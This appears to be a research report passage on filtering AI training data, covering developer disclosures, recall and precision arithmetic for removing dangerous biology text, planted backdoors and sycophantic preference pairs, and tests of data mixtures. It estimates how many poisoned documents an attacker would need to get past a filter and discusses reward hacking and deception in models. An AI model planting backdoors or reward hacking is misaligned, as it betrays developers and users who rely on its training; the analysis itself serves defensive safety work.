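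Some summaries are also hard to find. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by AIAL, a research lab in Ireland, describes finding some of them by accident.

### What developers disclose about filtering

Most companies describe their filters too generally for use in the calculation. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI writes that it filtered the text "for quality and safety". It says its measures to keep out illegal content may include keyword rules, matching against known files and classifiers, but it doesn't give their recall or precision, or the amount of text they removed. The training data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, and its only example is reducing personal information.

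Anthropic states that the filtering for Claude Sonnet 5.5 included "deduplication and classification". *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives more detail, but its account of how DeepSeek built the dataset is about quality. For example, DeepSeek removed poor machine translations and the output of weaker models. The account does not mention filtering out dangerous knowledge.

OpenAI was more specific about the open-weight model it released in August 2025, saying it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). In the same article, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI called the large companies "incredibly secretive" about pretraining and attributed this to competition and copyright worries.

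That model also shows why a general statement isn't enough. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite a study that found the model's filtering ineffective, although filtering had greatly reduced models' knowledge of the same field in other experiments. They add that precise comparisons are difficult because developers often don't publish how much data they filtered or how much computing power they used to filter it.

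### Backdoors and dangerous knowledge

The count rule has its best support for planted backdoors, but the recall calculation fits them poorly because it assumes that the amount of target text grows with the dataset. If an attacker plants *N* documents, a filter with recall *R* misses *N* × (1 − *R*) of them, however much other text the developer collects. If 250 documents are enough, an attacker facing a filter with 98% recall must plant about 12,500. The required recall rises with the dataset only if larger collections also give attackers more places to plant text, which is plausible for web pages but hard to measure.

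A filter's average recall may also be a poor guide to how well it stops an attacker, because poisoned documents resemble one another and the filter may catch nearly all of them or almost none. It makes more sense to limit how much text any one source can contribute and look for unusual patterns that recur across documents than to aim for 99.97% recall on a general test set.

The limit of 420,000 tokens is almost certainly too strict for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist may have missed about 77,000 target documents. At the average length of their documents, these would contain about 94 million tokens, more than 200 times the limit. Yet the models trained on the filtered data did no better than chance on the harder biology test.

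Gu and colleagues' results suggest a different calculation, based on how often each fact appears:

**required recall = 1 − threshold frequency ÷ original frequency**

Suppose a dangerous detail appears 10 times per billion tokens. The rough extrapolation from the biography experiments suggests that a model with 8 billion parameters would need to see it about 0.1 times per billion tokens to learn it, so the filter would need 99% recall. For a model with 80 billion parameters, the threshold would be about 14 times lower and the required recall would be 99.93%. More data of the same kind wouldn't change either figure. A developer who follows this rule should test the filter again when the model grows, even if the dataset stays the same.

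Casper and colleagues ask whether unsafe abilities could emerge from harmless data that a filter has correctly approved. The filter's recall would not measure this risk. In their reading of the evidence, removing text about whole fields of science or engineering provides lasting protection, but removing text about narrower scientific topics does not. One possible reason is that a model can reconstruct a narrow topic from the rest of the field.

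### Persona traits and sycophancy

For a trait without a trigger, the important quantity seems to be the share of bad examples among those that resemble the situations where people will use the model. If 5,000 of the 10 million answers in a fine-tuning set are bad, the overall share is 0.05%. But if those 5,000 all belong to a group of 50,000 answers to cooking questions, the share in that group is 10%, and Dubiński and colleagues' recipe experiment suggests that the model could misbehave on prompts like those questions. A developer should therefore calculate the share for each kind of task as well as for the whole dataset.

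Filtering may not be the best tool for these traits either. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe how an AI could deceive people or cheat in training. But Tice and colleagues got a much larger improvement by adding documents about well-behaved AI, without removing anything. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) credits better alignment in GPT-6 Astra partly to the composition of its pretraining data, but doesn't explain whether this meant removing text or adding it.

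A reader of Tice and colleagues' work objected to removing all discussion of AI misbehaviour. A model that had never read about reward hacking would probably try it less often during training. But if the model did discover it and earn a reward, the reader expected it to become more misaligned, because it would lack the context to recognise the behaviour as a fault. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the argument fits the success of inoculation prompting, which changes what a bad example means to the model instead of removing it.

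With sycophancy, it isn't clear what the filter should catch. Blank and colleagues found no openly sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3's preference data, so a filter for it could have perfect recall and change nothing. If the filter instead targets every delta-learning pair, the developer would have to remove about 115,000 of the 125,000 pairs, or 44% of the whole dataset, to get down to the 10,000 that had little effect when used alone.

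Filtering pairs one at a time would also be very inefficient. Suppose the filter scores each pair, and slightly sycophantic pairs score 1% of a standard deviation higher on average than neutral ones. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off that removes 10% of the neutral pairs removes only 10.2% of the sycophantic ones. A stricter cut-off removes more of both kinds in nearly equal proportions. Choosing similarly sycophantic teachers, as Blank and colleagues recommend, avoids this problem.

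### The cost of removing too much

Lowering a filter's cut-off to raise recall also removes more harmless text. Shilov and colleagues put the precision of O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist at 44% when its recall was 98%. But precision depends on how common the target text is:

**precision = p × R ÷ fraction of the data removed**

If target text made up 0.01% of the data and a filter with 98% recall removed 8.4% of all tokens, precision would be only about 0.12%. On a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, the developer would discard 1.26 trillion tokens to remove about 1.5 billion harmful ones.

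The harmless text that a filter removes tends to come from subjects close to its target. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter for weapons knowledge mainly damaged what the model knew about ordinary chemistry and biology. Averages over many general tests could hide that loss, so a developer should also test the subjects closest to the target. In cybersecurity, harmful and harmless text are even harder to separate, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

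Larger models may be less affected by the loss of harmless text, as they were in Rathi and Radford's experiments, at least while good training data is plentiful.

### Testing data in the mixture

Even with a perfect label for each document, we couldn't predict what a model learns from all of them together. Clean data made Clarke and colleagues' reward-hacking examples more harmful, but it almost cancelled the effect that Kaczér and colleagues' bad legal advice had on answers to unrelated questions. Testing a dataset by itself could therefore underestimate the danger of the reward-hacking examples and exaggerate the danger of the legal advice.

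A better test would train two small models on the developer's planned mixture, but replace the suspect data in one with harmless data of the same kind. Both would then answer ordinary questions and questions that resemble the suspect data. The order of training and the later stages should match the real run as closely as possible, since either can strengthen or remove a behaviour.

Developers already do something similar for quality. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes considering how different collections of text interact, as well as the quality of individual samples. DeepSeek used a series of test runs that increased both model size and the amount of data. The same runs could include tests for unwanted behaviour with little extra work. The main weakness of these runs is that a small model may fail to learn something that the full-sized one will.

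### Whether larger models need stricter filters

Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem in their August 2026 review. They say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need increasingly extensive filtering.

By the calculations above, more training data could require a better filter if the number of harmful examples decides what a model learns, and a larger model could require one whether the number or the share decides. Developers usually increase data and model size together, so a filter's failure at large scale wouldn't show which increase caused it.

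To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of harmless text, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on one filtered dataset, then train one size on several datasets that contain the same harmful text missed by the filter but different amounts of harmless text. They would also need to measure each model's knowledge directly, not just compare it with an unfiltered model. Small models can't answer this question, and large ones are expensive to train more than once. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may not discover that a filter was too weak until the end of a long training run, and might then have to start over.
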